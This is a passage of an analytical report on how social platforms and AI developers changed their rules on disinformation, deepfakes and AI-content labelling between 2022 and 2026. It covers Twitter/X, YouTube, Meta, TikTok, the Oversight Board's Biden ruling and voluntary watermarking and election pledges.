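The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation dates from 2018. A 2022 revision contains 128 measures, and each company chooses which to sign up to. Twitter had agreed to follow the code before Musk took over. In February 2023 it was the only major platform that did not submit a complete progress report, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023). Its report had little data and no commitment to empower fact-checkers. On 26 May, Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, announced that Twitter had left the code.

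Twitter withdrew from the code outright and gave no reason. It had neither confirmed the move nor answered requests for comment when Silicon UK's *Twitter Quits EU Code Of Practice On Disinformation* appeared. Twitter may have left to save money, as DW's *EU* (2023) links Musk's rollback of moderation policies to his efforts to make the company profitable. Musk's views on free speech would also explain the decision. Leaving also freed Twitter from awkward disclosures. According to Cyprus Mail's *Twitter cannot hide from EU rules after exit from code* (2023), signatories had to report how much advertising revenue they had kept from reaching people spreading disinformation, how many political ads they had accepted or rejected, and what manipulative behaviour they had detected.

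Breton replied that fighting disinformation would become a legal obligation under the DSA on 25 August. Twitter left the code three months before that date and never claimed that the coming law had made the code unnecessary.

### YouTube drops a rule on past elections

A week later YouTube also withdrew a rule, but unlike Twitter it gave its reasons. Since December 2020 it had removed videos that falsely claimed widespread fraud, errors or glitches in past US presidential elections, and on 2 June 2023 it stopped. YouTube said in *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* that it had removed tens of thousands of videos. It argued that this curbed some misinformation but could also curtail political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence or other real-world harm". Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reports that a spokesperson, asked how YouTube had determined this, pointed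 back to the statement.

When YouTube stopped removing false claims of fraud in the 2020 election, it kept its rule on manipulated media and its other election rules, including those against misleading people about how to vote. Its free-speech argument is reasonable, because the election was two and a half years old and people were going to argue about it in the next campaign whatever YouTube did. But YouTube also faced other pressures. Twitter had already stopped removing such claims, and Pitt Cyber records that Meta had quietly begun to allow them in political ads in November 2022, which left YouTube as the strictest of the three. In June 2023 a Senate committee letter also revealed that layoffs had left YouTube with one global lead on misinformation policy. In September 2025 YouTube went further and said it would readmit creators it had banned under its election and COVID-19 rules.

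Wenn (2023) found in *How Meta, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube plan to address 2024 election misinformation* that most of the companies' written rules on elections were the same in mid-2023 as at the 2022 midterms, but that the companies enforced them inconsistently.

### The Kamala Harris video

One video tested X's rule and YouTube's labels in July 2024, soon after Kamala Harris became the expected Democratic candidate for president. Christopher Kohls, a conservative video-maker who posts as "Mr Reagan", added an AI imitation of Harris's voice to one of her real campaign advertisements. The voice calls Harris "the ultimate diversity hire" and Biden the "ultimate Deep State puppet". Kohls posted the video on X on 26 July with a caption that called it a parody, but nothing in the video itself indicated that it was a parody or had been altered.

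At 7:11 that evening Musk shared the video without Kohls's caption, writing "This is amazing" with a laughing emoji. Public Citizen's *Letter to Elon Musk and X* reports that the video had more than 129 million views by about noon on 29 July. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk shares deepfake ad of Kamala Harris on X* (2024) gives 128 million views for Musk's post and 6 million for Kohls's, so the version without the word "parody" got roughly twenty times as many views.

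The April 2023 rule, then in force, allowed X to label or remove media that were deceptively fabricated or shared, and were also likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues, endanger public safety or do serious harm. Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, argued that the clip met all these tests. It asked X to take the video down, or at least to label it, reduce its visibility and turn off likes and reposts. X had not labelled Musk's post when Silicon Republic checked on 29 July. At the end of the month, Indicator found that Community Notes had not produced a label either, because contributors were disagreeing along party lines.

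Musk defended the video as a parody, and the rule exempted satire as long as it did not cause significant confusion about authenticity. Public Citizen replied that neither a later statement nor a caption outside the video could undo the deception. It also pointed out that the most exaggerated lines come late in the clip, when fewer people are still watching. Gerrit-Jan Zwenne, a law professor quoted in Leiden University's *Does Elon Musk have to abide by his own code of conduct*, thought a disclaimer was what made such a post permissible, and Musk's post had none. He doubted that any European regulator would act.

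Indicator disagreed about the harm, and doubted that anyone whom a warning label might influence had really believed Harris said these things. The satire exemption depends on how many viewers were confused, which nobody measured, so the case for removal is weak. The case for a label is better, since it would only have restored the information that Musk left out. But the rule was only that X "may" add one, so outsiders could not prove a breach, as with the hedged wording of 2020. In practice, a label would have required either X's employees to correct the company's owner or volunteers to agree about a campaign video in an election year.

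YouTube had fewer excuses, because Kohls had marked the clip as a parody there too and, Indicator assumed, had declared his use of AI when he uploaded it. If so, YouTube did not need to detect anything. In March 2024 the company had promised a "prominent label" for AI videos on sensitive topics such as elections, and its mock-up showed the label on top of the video. But on the Harris clip, viewers saw the label only if they clicked "more" in the description.

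### X rewrites the rule and reports no change

Between October 2024 and April 2025, X merged its rules on synthetic media, impersonation and spam into a single policy called "Authenticity". X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* (2025) says X did this "without removing or changing any current policy language". But an appendix to the same filing compares the old and new texts and marks a good deal of language as removed.

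| | February 2020 | April 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media covered | Synthetic or manipulated | Also genuine media in a false context | As in 2023 |
| Satire | No exemption in the announcement | Exempt unless it causes significant confusion | Not mentioned; non-deceptive sharing allowed |
| Borderline cases | Depends on the answers to three questions | X will "err toward removal" | Sentence deleted |
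| Sanctions named | Label, warning, reduced visibility, removal | The same, and locking or suspending accounts | Restricted reach, removal, loss of features, locking or suspending accounts; no label |

X's *Authenticity* (2025) also no longer lists labels among its sanctions, which still include deleting posts, restricting their reach and locking or suspending accounts. X kept the power to label posts, since the California filing still mentions it in its general account of how X moderates them. But nine months after the dispute over the Harris video, X had dropped its specific commitment to consider labels for synthetic media.

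This narrows the text, and outsiders can document it in such detail only because a California law requires X to file comparisons of its terms. X challenged that law in court, and on 4 March 2025 a federal judge permanently barred California from enforcing several of the law's reporting requirements against X. X then left those sections out of its April filing.

### Meta ends fact-checking in the United States

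On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its eight-year partnership with independent fact-checkers in the US and replace it with user-written notes modelled on X's. Meta did not change its rules on synthetic media that day, but since 2020 Facebook had sent fact-checkers nearly all the manipulated media that its deepfake ban did not cover. In 2024 Meta had also moved from removing AI fakes to labelling them. Without fact-checkers, American users who see something like the slowed Nancy Pelosi video, which involved no AI, depend on volunteers to warn them.

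Zuckerberg said Meta was ending the program because fact-checking had reached a point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hammer, 2025, *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*). He also referred to the political environment after Trump's election victory, according to *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*, by Sanders and Catalanello (2025), who write for PolitiFact, which lost the work. Capital Brief's *Meta ditches fact-checks for X-style content moderation system* adds that Zuckerberg had dined with Trump in November and then donated $1 million to the inauguration fund.

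Political pressure best fits the date of Meta's decision to end its fact-checking programme, thirteen days before Trump was to take office. Ownership does not explain the decision, since Zuckerberg ran the company when it set up the programme and when it ended it. Cost is a weak explanation because the programme outlasted earlier staff cuts. According to Pitt Cyber's log, Meta ended contracts for 200 content moderators in January 2023 and laid off more than 100 trust and safety staff. A Senate committee reported that June that the company had laid off 80% of its staff working on election issues. Zuckerberg may well have meant what he said about censorship, because he had complained before the election that the White House pressed Facebook to suppress COVID-19 posts, but he could have held that belief for years and acted on it when doing so became politically useful.

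### Companies prune their EU commitments

Meta kept its fact-checkers outside the US for the time being. Other companies were reconsidering theirs because the EU's voluntary code was due to become a formal code of conduct under the DSA on 1 July 2025. The European Commission would then use it as a benchmark for compliance with the law. On 22 January the Commission published the measures each company was willing to sign for the new version, as Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* reported. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) counted the measures signed by eleven services of Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok and compared them with 2022.

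| Chapter of the code | Signed in 2022 | Signed in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Tools and information for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Integrity of services | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| All chapters | 855 | 586 | −31% |

YouTube, Google Search and LinkedIn left the fact-checking chapter entirely. Google said the measures were not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way for its services to reduce disinformation. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, had already written to the Commission that integrating fact-checks "simply isn't appropriate", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). *Scoop* also notes that Google had never used fact-checks in content moderation, so the company was withdrawing a promise it had largely not carried out.

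LinkedIn considered fact-checking disproportionate to its low risk of disinformation. It also dropped the measures on showing users the origin and edit history of digital content, arguing that they would require it to develop the technology itself rather than adopt an existing standard such as C2PA. Democracy Reporting International found no basis in the code for that reading.

TikTok kept some fact-checking measures on the condition that similar services did the same. Facebook and Instagram each kept nine of eleven, but Meta noted that it would review them in light of its January announcement. The fall in political advertising measures has a more innocent explanation, since Google and TikTok said they no longer accepted such ads. They could still have committed to reporting how well they enforced the ban.

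EFCSN found it incongruous that companies accepted these measures while they were voluntary and withdrew as the code gained legal force. The companies may have agreed to measures freely when there was little consequence for missing them, then reconsidered once a regulator could enforce them. If so, the 2025 lists are less ambitious than the 2022 lists but more accurately reflect what the companies were willing to do.

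Signing the code had not guaranteed much anyway. EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) examined what the same four companies had reported for the first half of 2024. Desmarais (2025) covered its verdict under the headline *Big Tech isn’t doing enough to fight disinformation, EDMO says*. *Accountability in name only* (2026) surveyed expert fact-checkers in 21 EU countries and found that they remained peripheral, with little insight into how their work affected platforms' decisions.

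### Rules on paper, fewer people to apply them

Every large platform kept its rules on synthetic media during these years, and several expanded them. In a comparison it later updated, EU DisinfoLab (2023) found that in September 2023 only Facebook and TikTok mentioned artificial intelligence in their disinformation policies. In 2024, Meta, YouTube and TikTok all referred to AI-generated content. Google and Meta also began requiring disclosure of synthetic content in political ads.

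The evidence that platforms reduced their means of enforcement is clearest at X, which lost most of its workforce while its rule got longer. The evidence is less direct at Meta and YouTube, where the reported cuts fell on election and misinformation teams and the companies may have replaced some of that work with software. TikTok does not fit the pattern. It added a disclosure requirement in March 2023 and a labelling tool that September, and Pitt Cyber's log has no staff cuts there, though a log of announcements could easily miss some. Staff cuts alone also don't show that enforcement fell. To know that, outsiders would need to compare how much synthetic media each platform acted on before and after the cuts, and for most platforms there is no earlier count.

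| Date | Change | Kind of reversal | Conditions at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Twitter stops removing claims of a stolen 2020 election | Enforcement withdrawn | Old owners; midterm election year |
| October 2022 to September 2023 | Twitter cuts trust and safety and election staff | Enforcement cut, text kept | New owner; cost-cutting |
| May 2023 | Twitter leaves the EU code | Promise withdrawn | New owner; cost-cutting; DSA duties three months away |
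| June 2023 | YouTube allows false claims about past US elections | Text narrowed | Layoffs; 2024 campaign under way; rivals already looser |
| January 2025 | Meta announces the end of US fact-checking | Enforcement withdrawn | Same owner; Trump about to take office |
| January 2025 | Google and LinkedIn leave the EU code's fact-checking chapter | Promise withdrawn | Code about to gain legal weight |
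| By April 2025 | X drops labels from its synthetic-media rule | Text narrowed | Owner had endorsed Trump; lawsuit over reporting duties |

The last column does not isolate causes, because several conditions usually changed at once. Within a few weeks, Twitter got a new owner, a drive to cut costs and a new approach to moderation, all of which would make cuts to moderation staff more likely. The companies also influenced one another. Meta copied X's notes, and TikTok made its commitments depend on its rivals', so the seven rows are not independent cases.

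The table also leaves out cases where conditions changed but a rule stayed in place. X's promise to consider labels lasted about two years after the sale, and TikTok kept adding rules for AI content while the US was moving to ban it. A fair test of whether new owners or elections cause reversals would have to count these cases too.

Meta provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In January 2025 it ended fact-checking in the US but kept it in the EU, where the law and politics were different. Its owner, finances and professed beliefs were the same in both places, which suggests that it was responding to outside pressure rather than cost or conviction. But Associated Press' *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025) described the change as "starting in the U.S.", and the same pattern would have appeared that month if Meta had planned to end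 fact-checking everywhere, one region at a time.

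## From removing fakes to labelling them, 2023 to 2024

In 2024, before it ended fact-checking in the US, Meta stopped removing deepfakes under the rule it wrote for them in 2020. It made the change after its Oversight Board took up a case about a seven-second video of Joe Biden. TikTok and YouTube introduced disclosure rules at about the same time. By the end of 2024, all three companies relied mainly on labels for realistic AI media that broke none of their other rules.

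### A looped video of Joe Biden

In October 2022 President Biden went to vote with his adult granddaughter, a first-time voter, and they exchanged "I Voted" stickers. He placed one above her chest, where she had told him to put it, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone later looped the footage of his hand touching her so that he seemed to be groping her. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted the looped version with a sexual song lyric and a caption calling Biden a "sick pedophile". According to the Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), another user reported the post as hate speech, and Meta closed the report automatically. That user appealed and, when a human reviewer left the post up, took the case to the Board.

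Facebook's rule on manipulated media did not apply to the clip, for two reasons. The rule covered only invented speech, and the clip changed what Biden appeared to do. The rule also covered only media made with AI, and whoever made the clip had used ordinary editing. Either reason was enough, so an AI-generated video of the same gesture would also have stayed up. Most of the Board's members also thought the loop was an obvious edit, which the rule exempted. A minority thought the clip could still mislead an average viewer and fell within the spirit of the rule.

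Fact-checking missed the post too. Copies of the video had gone viral in January 2023, and fact-checkers had rated many of them. But they had rated the video together with its caption, and Meta's matching software then labelled only posts that had both. This post had a different caption and about 30 views, too few to put it high in the fact-checkers' queue. Meta matched captions for a sensible reason, since some people share a fake to expose it, but this meant anyone could repost the video without its label by writing a new caption.

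### Upheld, and incoherent

On 5 February 2024 the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the post up because it broke none of Meta's rules, but the Board also called Meta's manipulated media rule incoherent.

The Oversight Board objected partly to the rule's scope. Meta told the Board that in 2020 it had considered videos of people speaking the most misleading kind and the easiest to detect reliably. The Board doubted that this was still true. Meta's reasoning also explains only why the rule was limited to speech, not why it was limited to AI. The Board saw no sense in leaving out audio, which gives listeners fewer clues that something is wrong. The experts it consulted agreed almost unanimously that the method of alteration should not matter. Michael McConnell, a co-chair, said in the Board's press release that the policy "makes little sense".

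The Board also objected that Meta had not said what harm it wanted to prevent, beyond people being misled. Under the human rights standards the Board applies, preventing people from being misled is not by itself a legitimate reason to restrict speech, although protecting the right to vote is. The Board therefore considered the rule too narrow and removal too severe, since a label could usually prevent the harm and removals could feed accusations of bias and cover-up.

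The Board made three recommendations. Meta should:

- extend the rule to audio, to actions as well as words, and to media altered by any method;
- define, in a single policy, the harms it aims to prevent;
- stop removing manipulated media that break no other rule, and instead attach a label to every copy, telling viewers that someone has significantly altered it and that it could mislead.

It advised against including photographs for now. If Meta labelled only a small share of altered photographs, people might assume that the rest were genuine. Meta's evidence from COVID-19 labels also suggested that labels lose their effect as people get used to them.

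Some Board members would have removed the Biden clip even under the existing rules. They argued that false evidence of a serious crime is defamatory and damages elections, and that a label does not prevent either harm. Meta had to follow the Board's ruling on the post but not its recommendations.

### What Meta adopted

Meta had begun reviewing its rule in spring 2023, and it announced the outcome on 5 April 2024. In its reply to the Board, *Altered Video of President Biden*, Meta marked all three recommendations "implementing in full". It would start putting "Made with AI" labels on video, audio and images in May, and in July it would stop removing content solely under the manipulated-video rule. It left this gap to give people time to learn how to declare their own use of AI. Meta would still remove anything that broke its other rules, such as its voter interference or bullying rules. It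 also said it "may" add a more prominent label to digitally altered media with a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter.

In *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, the Oversight Board welcomed this as full implementation, which was too generous. The Board had asked for a label on misleading alterations made by any method. Meta's ordinary label appeared only when its systems detected a signal of AI or the person posting declared its use, so the looped Biden video that had started the process would still not have received one. The high-risk label did cover ordinary editing, but Meta had not promised to use it in any particular case. The Board had also asked for a definition of harms that went beyond deception, but the closest Meta's answer came to one was the risk of deceiving the public.

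Meta also went further than the Board by labelling photographs, which drew the first complaints. The photographer Peter Yan asked the head of Instagram why a real picture of Mount Fuji had a "Made with AI" tag when he had only cleaned up some spots in Photoshop. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled 'Made With AI' When They're Not* (2024) shows the same tag on an Istanbul street scene after someone used Photoshop's Generative Fill to remove a speck of dust. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, made a similar complaint, according to The Jerusalem Post. Meta would say only that it used "industry-standard indicators", so in June PetaPixel tested Photoshop's tools to find out which ones triggered the tag (*This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as 'Made With AI'*, 2024).

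In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. The new wording was more accurate, because nobody had made Yan's photograph with AI, but it was also vaguer. TikTok had chosen "AI-generated" for its own label with the help of research by David Rand of MIT, who found that people widely understood the term.

Then in September Meta moved the label for images that someone had edited with AI into the menu behind the three dots on a post, where users had to scroll to find it. Fully AI-generated images kept a visible label. Engadget's *Meta hides warning labels for AI-edited images* objected that this made doctored pictures much harder to recognise. The photographers had complained about labels on trivial edits, but Meta distinguished between editing and generating. Its rule treats a holiday picture with the dust removed the same way as a real photograph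 of a minister to which someone has added a bundle of cash with AI. According to its help page, Meta still made this distinction in 2026, and applied it to posts, reels, stories and threads.

Distinguishing cosmetic edits from material ones would have separated those two pictures. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops industry guidance, recommends this distinction in *Towards Responsible AI Content* but admits that nobody can define it completely. Colour correction, for example, is usually cosmetic, but not if it changes a politician's skin colour.

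The Board had also asked how many labels Meta applied in the first 90 days. Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, updated in February 2025, instead gives figures for 1 to 29 October 2024, about five months after labelling began. Facebook users saw more than 360 million labelled items in that period. They viewed the labels over 380 billion times and interacted with them about 26 million times, or roughly once for every 15,000 views. The ratio on Instagram was similar. People can read the words "AI info" without clicking, but even fewer are likely to search a menu for a label than to click one they can already see.

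### Better rule or weaker promise?

Between 2023 and July 2024, Meta extended its rule on AI fakes to more kinds of content but replaced removal with labelling. In one fake of Ruth Calder, the invented candidate from the earlier examples, AI makes her confess to taking bribes. In another, AI makes her silently hit a police officer. If neither broke any other rule, Facebook in 2023 would have removed the confession and, unless a fact-checker stepped in, done nothing about the assault. From July 2024 both would stay up, with a label if Meta detected the AI or the person posting declared it.

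There is a good case that this was an improvement, because the old rule did not cover many equally deceptive fakes. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Oversight Board Case of Altered Video of President Biden* classes the decision as expanding expression. Meta had consulted more than 120 stakeholders in 34 countries, and says a majority wanted removal only for the highest-risk content that could be tied to harm. In its survey of more than 23,000 people in 13 countries, 82% favoured warning labels on AI-generated content that shows people saying things they did not say.

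That survey result is relevant because it concerns the content that Facebook used to remove. But Meta's reply doesn't give the number of respondents who would have preferred removal. Support for labels doesn't rule out support for removal, as Twitter's 2020 consultation had shown. The survey also asked about warning labels, and the label "AI info" gives little warning.

Čejková (2026), in *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, takes the less favourable view. She compared successive versions of Meta's published standards and found that in July 2024 the company shortened its section on manipulated media and moved it from the misinformation that Meta removes to the content that it labels. She argues that this leaves users to check content themselves, though they differ in attention and media literacy. Meta can still remove some fakes under its other rules, as her main example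 shows. In early 2026 an AI-made news report on Facebook announced the death of a well-known Czech cardiologist and used his fabricated testimony to promote a miracle cure. Meta eventually removed it, probably because it bans the promotion of such cures, but a fake confession by a politician might not break any comparable rule.

The decision to label more and remove less was well founded, and Meta made it openly, with reasons and three months' notice. X, by contrast, deleted labels from its policy a year later while reporting no change. The details of Meta's new policy weakened its commitment more than the decision itself did. Facebook had promised "we will remove", but for the most dangerous fakes it now said that it "may" add a prominent label. Within five months of launch, it had also made the ordinary label vaguer and, for edited images, moved it out of sight. How much protection users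 lost is unknown, because Meta never published how many videos it had removed under the old rule.

### Disclosure on TikTok and YouTube

TikTok was the first of the three to require creators to disclose AI content. Its new rules took effect on 21 April 2023, according to Popular Science's *TikTok is taking on the conspiracy theorists*. TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* required clear disclosure of synthetic or manipulated media showing realistic scenes, for example with a sticker or caption such as "fake" or "altered". Even with disclosure, TikTok banned all synthetic likenesses of private individuals, and those of public figures if used for endorsements. Miguel also lists a ban on footage spliced or combined in a way that might mislead people about real events, which covers many cheapfakes.

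That September, TikTok's *New labels for disclosing AI-generated content* (2023) introduced a label that creators could switch on themselves, and the company began testing automatic ones. In May 2024 TikTok started reading Content Credentials in uploaded files. By then more than 37 million creators had used the manual label, according to TikTok's *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024). That figure counts creators who used the label at least once and doesn't measure how many AI videos went unlabelled. Unlike Meta, which replaced a ban with labels, TikTok added labels to its existing bans. The 2024 announcement repeats that TikTok prohibits harmfully misleading AI content "whether it's labeled or not".

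YouTube announced on 14 November 2023 that creators would have to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content. *Our approach to responsible AI innovation* warned that those who consistently failed to do so could have videos removed or lose their place in the programme that pays them. When YouTube released the disclosure tool on 18 March 2024, *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* said only that the company would "look at enforcement measures" in the future, to give creators time to adjust. The rule therefore began with no penalty in force, although YouTube's help page later listed penalties again.

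Under the rules in YouTube's March post, creators had to disclose a swapped face, a real building made to look as if it were burning, or a fake tornado heading for a real town, but not beauty filters, colour adjustment, an AI-written script or a unicorn in a fantasy world. The test was whether the change could mislead viewers about what had happened. This came much closer than Meta's line to separating material edits from cosmetic ones, but it relied on creators to apply the test honestly.

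YouTube's disclosure rule at first covered realistic content made with any editing tool, not only AI. An earlier version of its help page, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, gave the example of altering a recording so that a singer seemed to miss a note. By October 2026 the page had become *Disclosing use of GenAI content* and required disclosure only when AI was used, so a creator who faked the missed note without AI no longer had to disclose it. YouTube had thus begun to distinguish content by how it was made, which the Board had told Meta to stop doing.

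### How a label reaches a post

A platform can label a post using information in the file or a disclosure from the person posting it. Using information in the file requires steps by several companies, and the platform controls only the last few.

| Step | How it can fail | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| An AI generator or editing tool adds a signal to the file | It adds none, or adds one for a trivial edit | AI developer or software maker |
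| Someone edits, saves or copies the file | The signal disappears, by accident or on purpose | The user, and makers of software that drops signals |
| The platform checks the upload for signals | It cannot read that kind of signal, or the file has none | Platform |
| The creator declares the use of AI | The creator does not know, misunderstands the rule or lies | Creator, and the platform that enforces the duty |
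| The platform shows a label | Few people see it, or they misread it | Platform |
| The creator or platform corrects a wrong label | No correction is possible, or a creator removes a correct label | Platform |

Partnership on AI's *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content*, which draws on case studies by companies and other organisations, reports that many people take AI labels as a verdict on whether something is true. For example, a photographer might use an AI tool to remove dust from a genuine picture. The tool records this in the file, the record survives the upload, and the platform reads it and adds a label. People may still conclude that the picture is fake, even though every step has worked.

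Suppose someone generates the video of Calder's confession with a tool that attaches Content Credentials, then films it playing on a screen and uploads the recording without declaring that it is AI-generated. The new file has no credentials from the generator. A hidden watermark might survive, if the generator added one and the platform can read it, or a classifier might recognise the video as AI-generated. If neither happens, the video appears without a label, beside other videos that have one. A more determined person could modify an openly available model so that it never adds a signal.

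Signals in files therefore work best when people are not trying to hide their use of AI. Self-declaration has the same weakness, and even honest creators often fail to declare. One platform told Partnership on AI that many of its creators did not know they had made AI edits that would trigger a label. Meta also does not require users to declare AI images, so an AI image without a readable signal may go unlabelled.

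Platforms can fill some of these gaps by detecting AI content themselves. When YouTube introduced automatic detection in May 2026, it also moved the label for realistic AI videos from the expanded description to just below the player, or onto the picture for Shorts. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* explains that creators who think the system is wrong can change the label in their settings. This protects honest creators from false alarms, but it also lets dishonest ones remove a correct label unless a reviewer steps in. Labels based on C2PA metadata are permanent, though the announcement applies this only to files whose metadata shows that they are fully AI-generated. The help page has no such limit, so it is unclear whether a creator could remove a label that resulted from a minor edit.

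Rijsbosch and colleagues' upload tests in 2026 tried to measure how often the whole sequence works. But the first step limits what any platform can promise. TikTok acknowledged in May 2024 that its automatic labels might increase only gradually, because a file has to carry the metadata before TikTok can recognise it. Meta labelled images from its own generator "Imagined with AI" as it made them, but it depended on other companies to add a signal to images from their generators and could not require them to.

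## What AI developers pledged about synthetic media, and what they delivered

Platforms can read signals in files only if AI developers put them there. Between July 2023 and September 2024, developers made four voluntary pledges about marking AI content or keeping their tools from producing harmful synthetic media. The White House secured one on AI in general, companies signed one in Munich on elections, and the other two concerned sexual images. None set a penalty for breaking it. Their wording ranged from firm to very loose, and only one led to regular progress reports, so outsiders know much more about some promises than others.

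### The watermarking promise to the White House

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), published by the White House, lists eight commitments, the fifth of which deals with synthetic media. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign up, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies agreed to develop "robust mechanisms", meaning provenance data, watermarks or both, for audio and visual content from their public systems. They also agreed to build tools to determine whether a piece of content came from their system. The watermark or provenance data should identify the service or model, but not the user.

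The promise does not cover text, content that people can readily tell from reality, or content designed to be recognisable as AI, such as an assistant's default voice. It applies only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as the example for image generators. The White House did not make clear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each release. If it meant July 2023, the promise covers most later image generators. If it meant the day of each release, a company could release a small, cheap model that makes convincing fake photographs of Ruth Calder, the invented candidate, and not have to mark them, as long as a stronger model was already on the market. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which brought in companies behind the frontier but left the same ambiguity.

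The pledge to develop a watermark also had no deadline. The duty to mark content covers systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", so it would never begin for a company that never finished its watermark. Such a company would have broken its promise to develop one, but nobody could say when. The companies promised to report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests, but these reports did not have to cover watermarking. According to KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*, White House chief of staff Jeff Zients acknowledged that the agreements defined no recourse if companies fell short, and said the administration would use "every lever" it had to enforce them.

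### An election accord for one year

At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, technology companies announced an accord on deceptive AI in elections. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) lists Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok as signatories, along with twelve others, including X. The number of signatories later rose to 27.

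The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively fake candidates, election officials and other important figures, or that mislead people about how to vote. The companies that signed it acknowledged that cheapfakes could do the same damage, but made no specific promise about them. They also excluded research models and models sold mainly to businesses from the accord.

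The accord's eight steps ran only "through 2024" and were full of qualifying words. Developers would be "working toward" attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI content, "as appropriate". Platforms would be "seeking to detect" deceptive content and "seeking to appropriately address" what they found, a response that "may include" publishing policies and giving users context. The companies also promised transparency, for example by publishing a policy, which most large platforms had already done.

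X had signed the accord five months before Elon Musk shared the altered Kamala Harris advertisement without its parody caption. The accord covers an AI imitation of a candidate's voice if it is convincing and deceptive. But X had promised only to seek an appropriate response, in line with its own policies and with particular care for satire. It could leave the post unlabelled and say it had considered the context. An outsider would have had to show that X made no attempt to find an appropriate response to prove a breach. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, had already called the pledges "entirely unenforceable".

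### Two pledges on sexual images

In April 2024 ten companies agreed to principles on AI-generated sexual images of children: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke joined in July. Two non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, wrote the principles with some of the companies. Parts of the principles, as set out in Thorn (2024), are much firmer than the Munich accord. They commit companies to finding and removing child abuse images in their training data, reporting confirmed cases to the authorities, and testing during development whether their models can produce such images.

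The clause on provenance is looser. It asks companies to develop state-of-the-art provenance or detection tools and to deploy measures against misuse, "such as considering incorporating watermarking", as far as technically feasible. A company could consider a watermark and decide against it without breaking this clause.

The second pledge, which the White House (2024) announced that September, also covered sexual images of adults who had not consented. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Common Crawl, which supplies web data for training, promised to source their datasets responsibly and safeguard them from such images. All but Common Crawl also promised to test their models for such output and to remove nude images from training data, though only "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". The announcement mentions Google and Meta, which both build image generators,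 only for steps on their search and social media services. Neither X nor xAI, the developer of Grok, is listed as a signatory to either pledge.

| Pledge | Signatories | What would clearly break it | Deadline | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Having a watermark but releasing a covered image model without any mark | None; in force until regulation | On models, not on watermarking |
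| Munich accord, February 2024 | 20, later 27 | Making no attempt at one of the eight steps | Expired at the end of 2024 | General transparency; a published policy could be enough |
| Child safety principles, April 2024 | 10, later 11 | Knowingly leaving abuse images in training data | None | Regular public progress reports |
| White House, September 2024 | 6 | Making no effort to keep abuse images out of a dataset | None | None stated |

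### What the accord's signatories reported

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) is the most detailed post-election assessment of the accord. It draws on three occasions when companies could report what they had done. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories, and 85% gave him at least some information. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website that September. In December the Brennan Center asked all 27 companies for more information, and 12 answered. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times.

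On average, companies addressed 66.4% of the eight commitments. The Brennan Center then rated whether each claim showed that a commitment was met, partly met or not met. It rated many "partly met" because the company had given little detail. Google cited a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers, but X told Warner only that its safety teams "remain alert" to attempts to manipulate the platform, and named no specific measures. Stability AI mentioned its membership of an industry initiative on content authenticity but did not say what it had contributed.

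These ratings are generous in one way, since the Brennan Center accepted every claim as the company reported it. They may also be too strict, because the Brennan Center describes the fourth pledge as a promise to label AI content and enforce policies, while the companies had promised only to seek an appropriate response that might include those steps. Some companies may have received a low rating for not doing things they had deliberately avoided promising. Neither problem affects the response rates, which show that companies that had pledged transparency often did not answer a simple request for information.

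The elections are poor evidence for or against the accord. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election, but nobody knows what would have happened without the pledges. Just Security, a law and policy journal, called the pledges "an admirable start" that lacked concrete benchmarks. The commitments ended with the year, as planned, which was too soon to show whether the companies would keep to them after the politics had changed.

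### Progress reports on child safety

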